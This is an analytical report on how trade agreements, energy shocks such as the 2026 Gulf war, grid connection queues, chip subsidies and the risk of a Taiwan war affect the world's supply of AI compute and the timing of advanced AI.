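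The shortage raised computer makers' costs. Apple raised Macintosh prices in September 1988 and blamed the cost of memory. The high memory prices did not last long enough to fund a new American manufacturer. In 1989, American computer and chip companies planned a joint memory producer called U.S. Memories, but they abandoned it in early 1990, after prices had fallen and potential investors had lost interest.

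The higher prices helped manufacturers that had already built their factories. Texas Instruments and Micron, which had stayed in the market, earned good profits, and so did the Japanese companies. Samsung had entered the business in 1983 and lost money for several years. The minimum prices did not apply to it, so it could expand while its Japanese rivals held back, and by 1993 it was the world's largest memory maker. Hyundai Electronics, from which SK Hynix later grew, also expanded. Both Korean companies had invested heavily before 1986, so the agreement didn't create the Korean industry, but it raised prices when they badly needed the money.

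The agreement therefore probably reduced the supply of memory for a year or two, then left the world with stronger additional suppliers. A tariff would be less likely to strengthen suppliers in this way. A minimum price rewards new producers for entering the market because producers keep the extra money that buyers pay. With a tariff, the government keeps that money, and a foreign producer may earn less than before. Only producers inside the United States benefit from the higher price a tariff creates.

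The 1986 agreement would become a better guide if the present dispute with South Korea ended in limits on prices or production. In its latest findings, the US Trade Representative's office complains of excess manufacturing capacity in South Korea and notes that Korean companies have more than 70% of the DRAM market, according to Lee. The office has so far proposed only tariffs. An agreement to restrict Korean memory production would reduce the world's supply of compute far more than tariffs would, because data centers outside the United States would also be short of memory.

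## What the 2026 Gulf war and studies of the power grid show about energy policy

Energy policies affect AI by changing what electricity costs or how soon a new site can get it. The 2026 war in the Persian Gulf tested how much the cost matters, because it raised energy prices across Asia, where companies make nearly all AI chips. The war began on February 28, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, mostly stopped. Six weeks later, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) predicted how keeping the strait closed for many more months would affect the supply of compute.

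### Epoch AI's prediction

The closure cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas, which is gas chilled into a liquid so that ships can carry it. Gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia but remained stable in the United States, which produces more gas than it uses. American export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not import more American gas. Building new terminals would leave American prices more exposed to shortages abroad.

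Taiwan, Japan and South Korea get 30–40% of their electricity from gas. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's electricity, and paid roughly $3 billion for it. Epoch AI put that at under 3% of TSMC's revenue, though with revenue of about $90 billion it was slightly over 3%. TSMC keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit, so it would still make money if its power bill rose tenfold, to about a third of revenue.

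Electricity is an even smaller part of the price of a finished AI chip. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000. If the suppliers spend 3% of that on electricity, it accounts for $300, less than 1% of the chip's price.

Epoch AI therefore rated the risk to Asian chip factories as low. It expected the Taiwanese and South Korean governments to cut off other businesses first if power ran short. It was more worried about planned data centers in Europe and Asia, where a 10–20% increase in total costs could stop some projects, and most worried about investment from the Gulf. It thought that even a long closure would do little harm to AI unless the war escalated dramatically.

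### Chip production during the closure

The closure lasted long enough to be a fair test. Iran lifted its blockade in mid-June after agreeing to extend a ceasefire, then declared the strait shut again within days, according to MarineLink's *Qatari LNG Carriers Re-Enter Hormuz as Traffic Through Strait Slumps* (2026). MarineLink's *Qatar-Linked LNG Tankers Resume Hormuz Transits* (2026) reports that some tankers were again carrying Qatari gas out in September. By then the price of liquefied gas in Asia had nearly tripled, according to Advance.hr's *Energetski šok već snažno trese južnu Aziju* (2026), so the shock was much larger than in April.

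TSMC's results show no sign of damage. Its revenue rose from $35.9 billion in the first quarter to $40.2 billion in the second and $46.7 billion in the third. The third-quarter figure is from Nordqvist (2026), *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. In April, the company expected its 2026 revenue to grow by more than 30% (TSMC, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), and in July it raised that forecast to slightly above 40%.

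Higher prices can also raise revenue, so it is only indirect evidence about the number of chips. But TSMC's executives, who had discussed helium and gas supplies at some length in April, mentioned neither in their prepared remarks in July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). They said they foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion plans. The gross margin did fall in the third quarter, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes this to growing shipments from TSMC's newest manufacturing process.

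Revenue is a worse guide for memory, because it also rises with prices. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix's third-quarter revenue more than quadrupled from a year earlier, at a time when memory prices were climbing steeply. Shipments are more informative. *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung shipped more of its newest high-bandwidth memory in the third quarter and that TrendForce expected the industry's total memory shipments to rise in the fourth.

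Taiwan's electricity supply held up too. *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (Chuang, 2026) described the island's energy supply as stable in late July, after the fighting had spread to the Red Sea. *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reported that the state utility, Taiwan Power, expected its fuel costs for the year to rise by more than NT$120 billion ($3.8 billion). But the government left electricity prices unchanged through December and sought NT$71.1 billion of public money, according to *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher* (Liu, 2026).

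The state therefore absorbed the increase. TSMC almost certainly could have paid much more for power, though this was never tested. An 8% share of the utility's extra fuel costs would have been about $300 million, less than 0.2% of TSMC's expected revenue for the year.

Poorer countries had no such protection. Before the war, Qatar supplied about 95% of Bangladesh's imported liquefied gas. Advance.hr reported a survey by the country's knitwear manufacturers in which 78% of factories had partly stopped production. The Straits Times' *Energy disruption hits Bangladesh and Pakistan as Gulf crisis worsens* (2026) describes both blackouts and factory shutdowns. Epoch AI had expected chip factories to keep running longer than other businesses in their own countries, but textile factories in a poorer country lost power first. Asian chip production was safe partly because richer buyers could pay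 more for the remaining gas.

The war did not show what would happen if gas stopped reaching Taiwan completely. The island stores less than two weeks' supply of liquefied gas, so a blockade of its ports could force power cuts at chip factories no matter how much TSMC was willing to pay.

### The helium shortage

Helium was a harder test than gas because chip factories have no good substitute for it. Taiwan was also unusually exposed. It bought nearly 88% of its imported helium and other rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). About 30% of the world's helium supply was still cut off in early November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

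Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other users of helium. It cited an estimate that chipmakers use 24% of the world's supply. If 30% of the supply disappears and chipmakers keep buying as much as before, everyone else must cut their use by 39% (30 out of the 76% they use now). This would hurt hospitals and laboratories, which use helium to cool magnets, but some of them can re-engineer their equipment to recycle it.

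Chipmakers seem to have kept their helium supply. TSMC had stocks and suppliers in several regions. *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US* (Yu, 2026) described a wider shift from Qatari to American helium. The worst case Marketplace found was Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, where one of three suppliers was restricting deliveries. A chemist it interviewed had heard of no plant closures. GlobalFoundries, which makes less advanced chips, expected the shortage to cost it about half a percentage point of margin each quarter, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update*.

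Although an input with no substitute lost almost a third of its supply for months, its most profitable users were barely affected. A similar shortage of high-bandwidth memory would affect AI companies, because they have few other buyers to outbid.

Governments reacted too late to make much difference. China banned helium exports on July 10, but it exports little, and an economist quoted in ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* (2026) expected little effect on the world market. The United States added helium to its list of critical materials in October, two years after it sold its federal helium reserve. Refilling a reserve now would worsen the shortage until the reserve was full, so a stockpile helps only if someone builds it before a shortage begins.

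### Data centers and investment in the Gulf

Before the war, American companies had large plans in the Gulf. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, American permission for the United Arab Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and more than $80 billion of AI investment deals with Saudi Arabia. By early April Iran had attacked Oracle and Amazon data centers there, disrupting Amazon's service, and had threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI.

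Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, and thought Gulf investment mattered more. Gulf investors were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, while total AI investment was heading for more than $1 trillion a year. If $50 billion a year disappeared and nobody replaced it, compute would end up about 5% below its previous path. That is a delay of 17 days if compute triples each year. Other investors would probably replace some of the money, so the delay would be shorter.

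This part of the prediction is much harder to score than the part about factories, because an investor who drops a Gulf project may never announce it, and the chips meant for it can go to another country. Nvidia's data center revenue more than doubled in the year to autumn 2026 despite any lost Gulf demand. That supports the view that the Gulf isn't critical to the world total, but it doesn't measure how much Gulf investors cut back.

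| Part of the supply chain | Epoch AI's risk rating in April | Outcome by December |
|---|---|---|
| Asian chip factories | Low | Correct: sales grew, with no known stoppages at the main AI chipmakers |
| American data centers | Low | Probably correct: local opposition and permits caused more trouble than fuel |
| Data centers in Europe and the rest of Asia | Medium | Not settled: fuel costs rose, but lost projects are hard to count |
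| Gulf data centers | Medium to high | Partly correct: attacks disrupted service, but the effect on new construction is not settled |
| Gulf investment in AI | High | Not settled: world spending grew, whatever Gulf investors did |

Epoch AI was right about the most important part of the supply chain, even though conditions turned out worse than it had described. Its success is less impressive because chipmakers had also come through most earlier disruptions. The other ratings were too vague for the outcome to refute them easily.

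### Why access matters more than price

Epoch AI cites an estimate that the electricity for one Nvidia H100 chip costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while its owner can rent it out for more than $15,000 a year. By the same figures, a one-gigawatt data center running at full capacity and paying 8 cents per kilowatt-hour spends about $0.7 billion a year on electricity and collects about $10 billion in rent. Doubling the price of power would cost the owner another $0.7 billion a year, whereas opening a year late would cost about $10 billion in revenue, while the chips lost value in storage.

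Not all of that revenue is profit, and an owner who expects a delay can send the chips elsewhere. But the gap is so wide that a developer should be willing to pay much more for electricity to get it a few months sooner. Energy policy therefore affects the supply of compute mainly by changing how long developers wait for power.

The wait is also a bigger problem for data centers than for chip factories. TSMC uses 25,000 gigawatt-hours a year, an average of less than 3 gigawatts for the whole company, while data center developers now ask for a third of that at a single site.

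In January 2026 TSMC's management said that its main cloud customers had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and that its own wafers were the bottleneck, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Newer developers without such plans have to wait in the queue.

### How a data center gets connected

A developer applies to the local utility, naming a site and the amount of power it wants. The utility's engineers simulate the grid with the new load added, usually at the time of year when demand is highest. They check whether any line would overload if another line or a power plant failed, and whether the voltage would stay within limits. If the grid fails the test, they list the upgrades needed and estimate the cost. The utility orders equipment and starts to build only after the developer signs an agreement and pays a deposit. A large site typically needs its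 own substation, where transformers reduce the high voltage of the transmission lines.

Queues form partly because the applications depend on each other. If ten developers want to connect to the same line, the upgrades the tenth needs depend on how many of the other nine go ahead. When one withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it. Applying costs little compared with the value of a connection, so developers file requests with several utilities for a single data center, and the utilities can't easily tell which requests are serious.

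Waiting for equipment adds more years. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait for a large transformer at 128 weeks in mid-2025, and at 144 weeks for the kind that connects a power plant to the grid. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, do much of the winding by hand, and need a special steel that few mills produce.

Gas turbines are just as scarce. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large ones. In December 2025 GE Vernova expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations. It planned to produce 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026, so the backlog alone would take about four years to clear. Turbine makers have expanded cautiously because demand collapsed after a boom around 2000 and, like memory makers, they fear another glut.

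### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid much of the wait by generating its own electricity. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up 100,000 chips in Memphis in about four months, using truck-mounted gas turbines because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. Small turbines, gas engines and fuel cells are easier to get than the large turbines in ordinary power plants. They usually burn more fuel per unit of electricity, and a site without a grid connection needs spare machines for repairs and breakdowns, but the extra fuel and machines cost much less than a year of lost rent.

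On-site generation has limits. The site needs a large gas pipeline, and if enough developers do this, the smaller machines will have waiting lists too. It can also provoke opposition, as it did in Memphis, where residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution from xAI's turbines. The county approved a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, long after the first had started running.

Companies can also build data centers abroad. Egan argues that slow permits and limited energy at home threaten American data centers, while some undemocratic countries can offer power and quick approval. The Gulf states were the obvious example, but the war has made building there riskier, which makes faster grid connections in the United States more valuable.

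### How much capacity is waiting for power

The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that about 20% of planned data center projects worldwide could be delayed unless governments and utilities dealt with the strain on grids. It reported that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, and that waiting times for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. The 20% figure does not measure how long each project would be delayed.

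We can turn this into a rough upper limit on the effect. Suppose 20% of each year's new compute arrives a year late. If the stock of compute triples every year, two-thirds of the compute at the end of a year is new, so about 13% of the total is missing at any time. That sets AI back by about seven weeks, according to the delay formula used earlier. The true figure is probably much lower, because chips are scarce and their owners can move them to sites that have power. Some projects also run late for reasons unrelated to the grid.

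The American grid has more spare capacity than the queues suggest. It must meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, so many power plants and lines run well below their limits for most of the year. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University measured this spare capacity in 22 regions that cover 95% of the country's peak demand. Using several years of hourly records, they calculated how much of a constant new load in each region would have to switch off to keep total demand below the region's past seasonal peak.

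"Rethinking Load Growth" found that the US grid had room for 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their electricity over the year, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours. If they gave up 1%, there was room for 126 gigawatts. For comparison, SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62 gigawatts of data centers in 2028.

These totals overstate what developers could connect now, because the calculation leaves out the limits of individual lines and substations, which often delay particular sites. It also assumes that the existing plants will keep running. But it shows that much of the shortage occurs during only a few hours a year, when data centers can use batteries or backup generators, or postpone some of their computing.

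### Which energy policies would change the supply of compute

Faster permits for long-distance power lines would help regions that can't import enough electricity, but only slowly. Developers proposed SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began building it in 2023. Halving that wait for a line proposed today would still add no capacity before the 2030s. Faster permits for substations, stronger wires on existing pylons and on-site turbines could help within one to three years, because these are quick to build.

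Nuclear licensing has an even longer lag. The owners of the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence in 2008, received it in 2012 and started commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That limit would have saved Vogtle about two and a half years out of more than fifteen. Reopening closed plants is faster, but few are suitable. The Three Mile Island reactor that its owner plans to restart for Microsoft has a capacity of 835 megawatts, less than 2% of what SemiAnalysis expects data centers worldwide to add in 2027.

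Clean-energy tax credits make new power plants cheaper to build, but they don't shorten the wait for a plant in the queue to connect to the grid. They matter more where developers can connect quickly or build solar panels and batteries next to a data center. Under a law of July 2025, new American wind and solar projects lose the main credits unless they began construction by July 4, 2026 or start operating by the end of 2027. The deadline probably led developers to start some projects earlier, leaving less new supply for later in the decade. Batteries kept their credits for longer, and those credits may matter more for data centers because batteries can supply power in the few hours when the grid has no spare capacity.

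A carbon price has little effect on data centers through their electricity bills. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a price of $50 a tonne adds 2 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about $175 million a year for the one-gigawatt data center above, or less than 2% of its rent. A carbon price could matter more if it closed coal plants before anything replaced them. In a region already short of power at peak times, a utility would then have to turn away new data centers or make them wait. This effect would be strongest where coal still provides much of the capacity.

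Rules about who pays for grid upgrades usually put more of the cost on data centers. This could slow construction, but AI developers can afford it. A $500 million bill for new lines and substations equals about 18 days of rent from a one-gigawatt site. The rules may have a greater effect on the queue of data centers requesting power. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a rule for the utility AEP Ohio under which new data centers must pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests to the utility then fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13.

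Some of the projects that dropped out may have been real, but a developer with a serious plan and secure funding now has fewer applicants to compete with. This happened within months, far sooner than any new power line could be built.

Such rules might also reduce local opposition. In PJM, the grid region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, the annual cost of reserving enough power plants for peak demand rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in the auction for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the total to data centers, including those not yet built. Households and other businesses pay much of this cost through their bills. A rule that shifts it to data centers removes one reason to ban them, though it doesn't address objections to their noise or water use.

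The cheapest way to speed up grid connections may be to let data centers accept occasional cuts to their power. A Texas law of June 2025 requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to be able to reduce their demand when the grid is close to failing. This protects other customers in an emergency, but it doesn't by itself get the data center connected earlier. A utility could also connect flexible sites before it finishes the upgrades they would otherwise need. Where the local lines are strong enough, this could make more power available within a year or two.

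## What evaluations and forecasts show about chip subsidies and disaster resilience

AI needs chips as well as electricity, and several governments now pay companies to build chip factories. The main American programme, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, set aside $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of what a company invests in chip production, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025.

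The CHIPS Act aimed to bring chip production to the United States, and it could fully achieve that goal without changing world output. Its effect on the world's supply of compute depends on additionality, the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the policy.

### What the CHIPS Act has paid for

By July 2026 the Department of Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to *Semiconductors* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Commerce had paid out only $13.1 billion by April, because most companies receive the money as they reach agreed milestones.

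Most CHIPS Act award money supports the kinds of chips that AI uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) reports that 59% went to projects for leading-edge logic chips, which manufacturers make with their newest processes, and about 20% to leading-edge memory. The Commerce Department expects the US share of global leading-edge logic production to rise from zero in 2022 to 20% by 2030, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025).

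The subsidies can close a wide cost gap. The median grant covered 14.2% of a project's capital cost, and the original 25% tax credit raised the government's share to about 39%. An American factory could then cost up to 64% more to build than an unsubsidised foreign one without costing its owner more (1 / 0.608 = 1.64). Todd Fisher, former chief investment officer of the CHIPS office, said in ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026) that most of the cost difference lies in construction, because chip factories are so automated. But foreign governments also subsidise factories, so the real gap is often wider.

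In *Industrial policy through the CHIPS and Science Act*, Hufbauer and Hogan (2025) put the Act's total subsidy, including tax credits, at nearly $200 billion. They expected it to raise American production of advanced chips sharply, but doubted that it was the best way to spend money on security. IBJ's *CHIPS act to ramp up U.S. semiconductor production* reports their estimate that each job would cost taxpayers about $185,000 a year, twice the average salary in the industry.

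### Whether subsidies add factories or move them

The main statistical evaluation so far, *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025), measures jobs. It compares 149 counties that already had chip facilities with other high-tech counties. The chip counties gained about 110 more chip jobs each, or roughly 16,000 in total. A second comparison, between counties with chip factories and counties with other chip businesses, gave a total of about 15,000. The increase began in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill, more than three years before the Commerce Department made its first award.

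June 2021 also fell during the global chip shortage, which gave factories a reason to hire regardless of what Congress did. Erten and colleagues cite stock prices and earnings calls as evidence that the industry was already counting on subsidies, but it is hard to separate the effect of those expectations from the effect of the shortage. We also can't learn from a comparison of American counties whether world output rose, because Arizona gains the same number of jobs whether TSMC's new factory there is an additional one or replaces one it would have built in Taiwan.

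Estimates of a subsidy's effect can depend heavily on whether they include projects that were already planned. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (2026) found that, under an American law subsidizing clean energy, renewable capacity grew by 82 megawatts more in areas with fossil-fuel jobs than in comparison counties. Without the projects that developers had planned before the law passed, the difference was only 27 megawatts. The proportion may differ for chip factories, but TSMC and Samsung had also announced large American factories before the CHIPS Act passed.

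The people who ran the programme disagree somewhat about its effect. Mike Schmidt, its former director, told ChinaTalk that a worldwide boom in factory construction was inevitable once AI took off, and that the act was about where companies would build. Fisher gave it more credit for speeding up construction, and said that his office used its grants to push companies to build additional factories in the United States. Schmidt's view is persuasive partly because he had an incentive to claim more for his own programme.

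Commerce's rules did little to favor projects that would not be built anywhere without a subsidy. GAO lists the need for a subsidy as a selection criterion only in the second call for applications, which covers suppliers of materials and equipment. That criterion is whether the project would be viable in the United States without the money, so a company could meet it even if it would otherwise build the same plant in Taiwan.

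A shortage of lithography machines may also limit how much chipmaking capacity subsidies add worldwide over the next few years. As long as ASML can't keep up with demand, a machine that goes to Arizona is probably one that another factory doesn't get. Subsidies could eventually lead ASML to expand, but that would also take years.

We can estimate what different degrees of additionality would mean for compute. Suppose that the United States reaches 20% of world leading-edge production, that this production limits the supply of compute, and that compute triples each year:

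| Share of American production that is additional | Increase in world production | Effect on AI timelines |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 7 days sooner |
| 33% | 7% | 23 days sooner |
| 100% | 25% | 74 days sooner |

Moving factories to the United States can reduce supply because American factories take longer to build and start up, by up to a year according to Brookings (2022). Suppose world capacity grows by 30% a year and a fifth of new factories open a year late because they are in the United States. Then 4.6% of world capacity is missing at any time (0.2 × 0.3 / 1.3), which delays AI by about 16 days. To make up for this, at least 23% of the American factories (4.6 / 20) would have to be additions rather than relocations. The threshold is probably lower, since companies can avoid some of the loss by starting their American factories earlier.

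Based on this evidence, I think that additionality is nearer the top of the table than the bottom, and that the effect on AI timelines is days or a few weeks in either direction.

### Programmes in Europe, Japan and China

The European Union's own Chips Act, adopted in 2023, aimed to mobilise up to €43 billion and double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the European Commission's own forecast was for the share to reach only 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) cites the cancellations of two German factories, Intel's €30 billion project in Magdeburg and Wolfspeed's in Ensdorf, as signs that money alone is not enough.

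Intel gave up nearly €10 billion of promised German aid for a factory in Magdeburg because it lacked customers and was losing money. Soon afterwards, having cancelled factories in three countries, it ran out of capacity (James, 2026, *Intel's fab roadmap examined*). If it had built the Magdeburg factory, more chips might now be on the way. So subsidies may fail to get a factory built when demand is weak, and companies build anyway when demand is strong. Subsidies probably add most when demand is moderate.

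Japan had more success with construction. The government offered up to ¥476 billion towards TSMC's first factory in Kumamoto, which started volume production in late 2024, about three years after the announcement. The factory makes older chips, mainly for cars and cameras, so it adds almost nothing directly to AI compute. But the Congressional Research Service reports that TSMC is now building a leading-edge factory next to it, and suggests that the experience and local suppliers from the first project may have influenced that decision.

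China's subsidies probably replace less chip production that would have happened anyway than American subsidies do. The third phase of China's national chip fund has 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion, according to *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026). Export controls stop Chinese companies from buying many of the best foreign AI chips, so domestic factories meet demand that TSMC can't. The controls also keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so these factories don't compete with TSMC for them. Without those machines, the factories produce fewer and weaker chips for the money.

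### The main American sites in December 2026

TSMC's first Arizona factory is increasing production and making a profit, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The company planned to start moving equipment into the second factory in late 2026 and into the third in September 2027, and had begun preparing the site of the fourth. It broke ground on a fifth on December 4, 2026, but has not said when production will start there (GeekRadar, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*, 2026).

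Several other large projects are years behind their original schedules:

| Site | Earlier planned start | Current plan | Reasons given for the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, second Arizona factory | 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Uncertain federal funding; AI demand later shortened the delay |
| Intel, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Too little demand from customers |
| Micron, New York | 2028 | Third quarter of 2030 | Shortages of labour and supplies |
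| Amkor, Arizona (packaging) | 2027 | 2028 | Larger project at a new site |

The subsidy programme caused some delay. Samsung postponed its factory in Taylor, Texas, while it waited for an award, and some reports attributed the delay to the slow release of federal money. The company has since decided to go ahead with a new factory in the state, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Semiconductor Projects Progress in New York, Texas & Elsewhere*.

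In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in exchange for the company's subsidies and removed the remaining milestones from its CHIPS award, so Intel no longer has to meet a production schedule. GAO reports that Intel's six projects will now count as complete once the company has spent $7.9 billion on eligible costs, whether or not the factories make any chips.

*TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that TSMC has added $100 billion to its planned American investment, for a total of $265 billion. Its $6.6 billion grant covers only 2.5% of that. The tax credit is worth much more, but it applies only to factories whose construction starts before the end of 2026. TSMC broke ground on its fifth factory less than four weeks before the deadline. The timing suggests the credit affected when construction began, though the threat of tariffs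 on companies without American factories gave TSMC another reason to build.

### Whether new factories will arrive in time

New factories may open too late to affect the arrival of advanced AI. GAO says that a chip factory takes two to five years to start operating. According to Downing (2026), *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*, TSMC's possible new campus in Texas would not start production until 2031. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly in 2028, a factory on that schedule would not yet be making chips.

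If AI develops slowly, an additional chip factory that opens in 2031 still increases the world's compute for many years. A sceptic can argue that the factory's location matters little for which country benefits. Chips and AI services tend to go to whoever pays most for them, so a country could gain more by using AI well than by making the chips.

Policies affect the supply of AI computing power at different speeds. A restriction on sales of finished AI chips can affect AI models within one or two years, because buyers need 6 to 12 months to obtain and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to train a model with them. A restriction on chipmaking machines might take about five years, and restrictions on memory and chip-design software fall somewhere in between. These estimates concern export controls, but similar differences apply to subsidies. Packaging lines expand faster than logic factories,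 and help for a half-finished factory adds capacity sooner than a grant for a new one.

The sceptic is therefore mostly right about factories that nobody has started. Construction takes two to five years, and installing the chips and training a model takes another one or two, so a grant made now would first affect AI models between about 2030 and 2034. That is too late for the AI Futures Project's mid-2028 estimate for automated coding, but it might be just in time for Kwa's 2032 estimate for the automation of AI research. Helping TSMC equip its second Arizona factory could matter sooner. TSMC blamed a one-year delay at the first factory on a shortage of workers who could install the machines, so work visas might do more for compute before 2030 than another large grant.

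### Resilience as insurance

Protection for existing factories works as soon as it is in place. It resembles insurance, because the owner gives up a little output every year to avoid a large loss in a bad one. Let p be the yearly probability of a disaster, L the share of a year's output that it would destroy, r the share of that loss that the protection prevents, and c the share of output given up each year to pay for it. Then

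expected change in output = p × L × r − c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year brings a 3% chance of a disaster that destroys 60% of a year's output. A protection scheme prevents a third of the loss and costs 0.5% of output a year. It saves 0.03 × 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.6% of output a year on average, so expected output rises by 0.1%. If the chance of disaster is only 2%, the scheme saves 0.4% and expected output falls by 0.1%. The scheme breaks even when the chance is 2.5%.

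Even when the scheme raises expected output, it lowers actual output in 97 years out of 100. So it probably delays advanced AI by a day or two, but has a small chance of preventing a much longer delay. Insurance against very large losses is worth slightly more than the formula implies, because delays grow more than proportionally with losses. When compute triples yearly, a lasting 50% cut delays AI by 230 days, 6.6 times as long as a 10% cut does, though the cut is only five times as large.

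Earthquake standards reduce chip output little overall. Bolting down machines and adding dampers costs money and may reduce production during installation, but hardly affects output afterwards. Such measures may partly explain why Renesas recovered faster in 2022.

Stockpiles can be cheap or very expensive, depending on what they contain. Stockpiling finished AI chips is a poor choice. If companies keep one month's production in storage and always use the oldest chips first, every chip reaches a data center a month late. That sets AI back by a month to protect against a one-month stoppage that may never happen. A reserve of helium, chemicals or spare parts costs far less. If a material makes up 1% of a factory's costs, a three-month supply costs 0.25% of one year's spending, and the factory can keep that supply for decades by replacing what it uses.

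Dispersing factories is the only one of these measures that would help much if an entire country stopped producing. Its drawback is mostly slower construction, which could reduce capacity by about 4.6% during the move, as calculated above.

### Insuring against a war over Taiwan

A war or blockade that stops chip production in Taiwan is the largest risk that dispersing production could protect against. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites forecasts from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. The forecasts put the chance of a Chinese invasion at 22% by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, which implies a chance of about 10% a year in 2028 and 2029 if China has not already invaded.

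The forecasts are at least several months old, and part of the period they cover has passed without an invasion. The article's author thinks 22% is a bit high and has bet against it. But the forecasts probably leave out a blockade or other limited conflict, which could also stop chip exports. A range of 3–10% a year seems reasonable for the calculations here, but nobody has a good way to narrow it.

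Estimates of the damage vary even more. The same article cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The second estimate seems too pessimistic for AI chips now that TSMC has a working factory in Arizona, but 20 months may be optimistic if the war also kills or scatters TSMC's engineers.

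The next table shows how far AI would be delayed after 20 months without Taiwanese production, assuming that the stock of compute would otherwise have tripled each year and that no existing chips wear out.

| Share of planned AI chip production that continues elsewhere | Delay after 20 months |
|---|---|
| None | 20 months |
| 10% | 15 months |
| 30% | 10 months |
| 50% | 6 months |

If production then returned immediately to its planned level, the delay would shrink quickly. The industry would more likely restart from a lower level, and most of the delay would last.

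At present the first two rows are the most realistic, because Taiwan has such a large share of leading-edge logic production. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) noted in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that, as of August 2025, TSMC still had to send its Arizona chips back to Taiwan for advanced packaging. They did not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. Amkor's packaging plant may therefore improve resilience as much as another logic factory would, for a much smaller grant.

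If dispersal raises the surviving share from 10% to 30%, in line with Commerce's target for 2030, a war would delay AI by nearly six months less. The premium delays AI by about 16 days if dispersal only moves factories and adds none. Dispersal therefore makes advanced AI arrive sooner on average if the chance of war between the factories' opening and that arrival is above about 9%.

At 3% a year, the cumulative risk passes 9% after a little over three years, and at 10% a year, within one year. But most of the risk in Manifold's forecasts falls before 2030, while many of the factories will still be under construction. If advanced AI arrives in 2028, the world will have paid much of the premium for almost no protection. The case for dispersal is much stronger if advanced AI is ten years away.

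### Whether a war could speed up AI

A war might also lead governments to spend far more on AI research. In December 2025, traders on another Manifold market, *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, put the chance at 18%, so they thought the loss of chips would probably outweigh any boom in military research.

This market is weak evidence. Only about 15 people seem to have traded in it, and they used play money. If there is no war, it pays nobody, so traders have little reason to research the question. If there is a war, the market will probably be settled by whether forecasts change for when general AI will arrive, which may happen long before anyone knows how the war affected AI itself.

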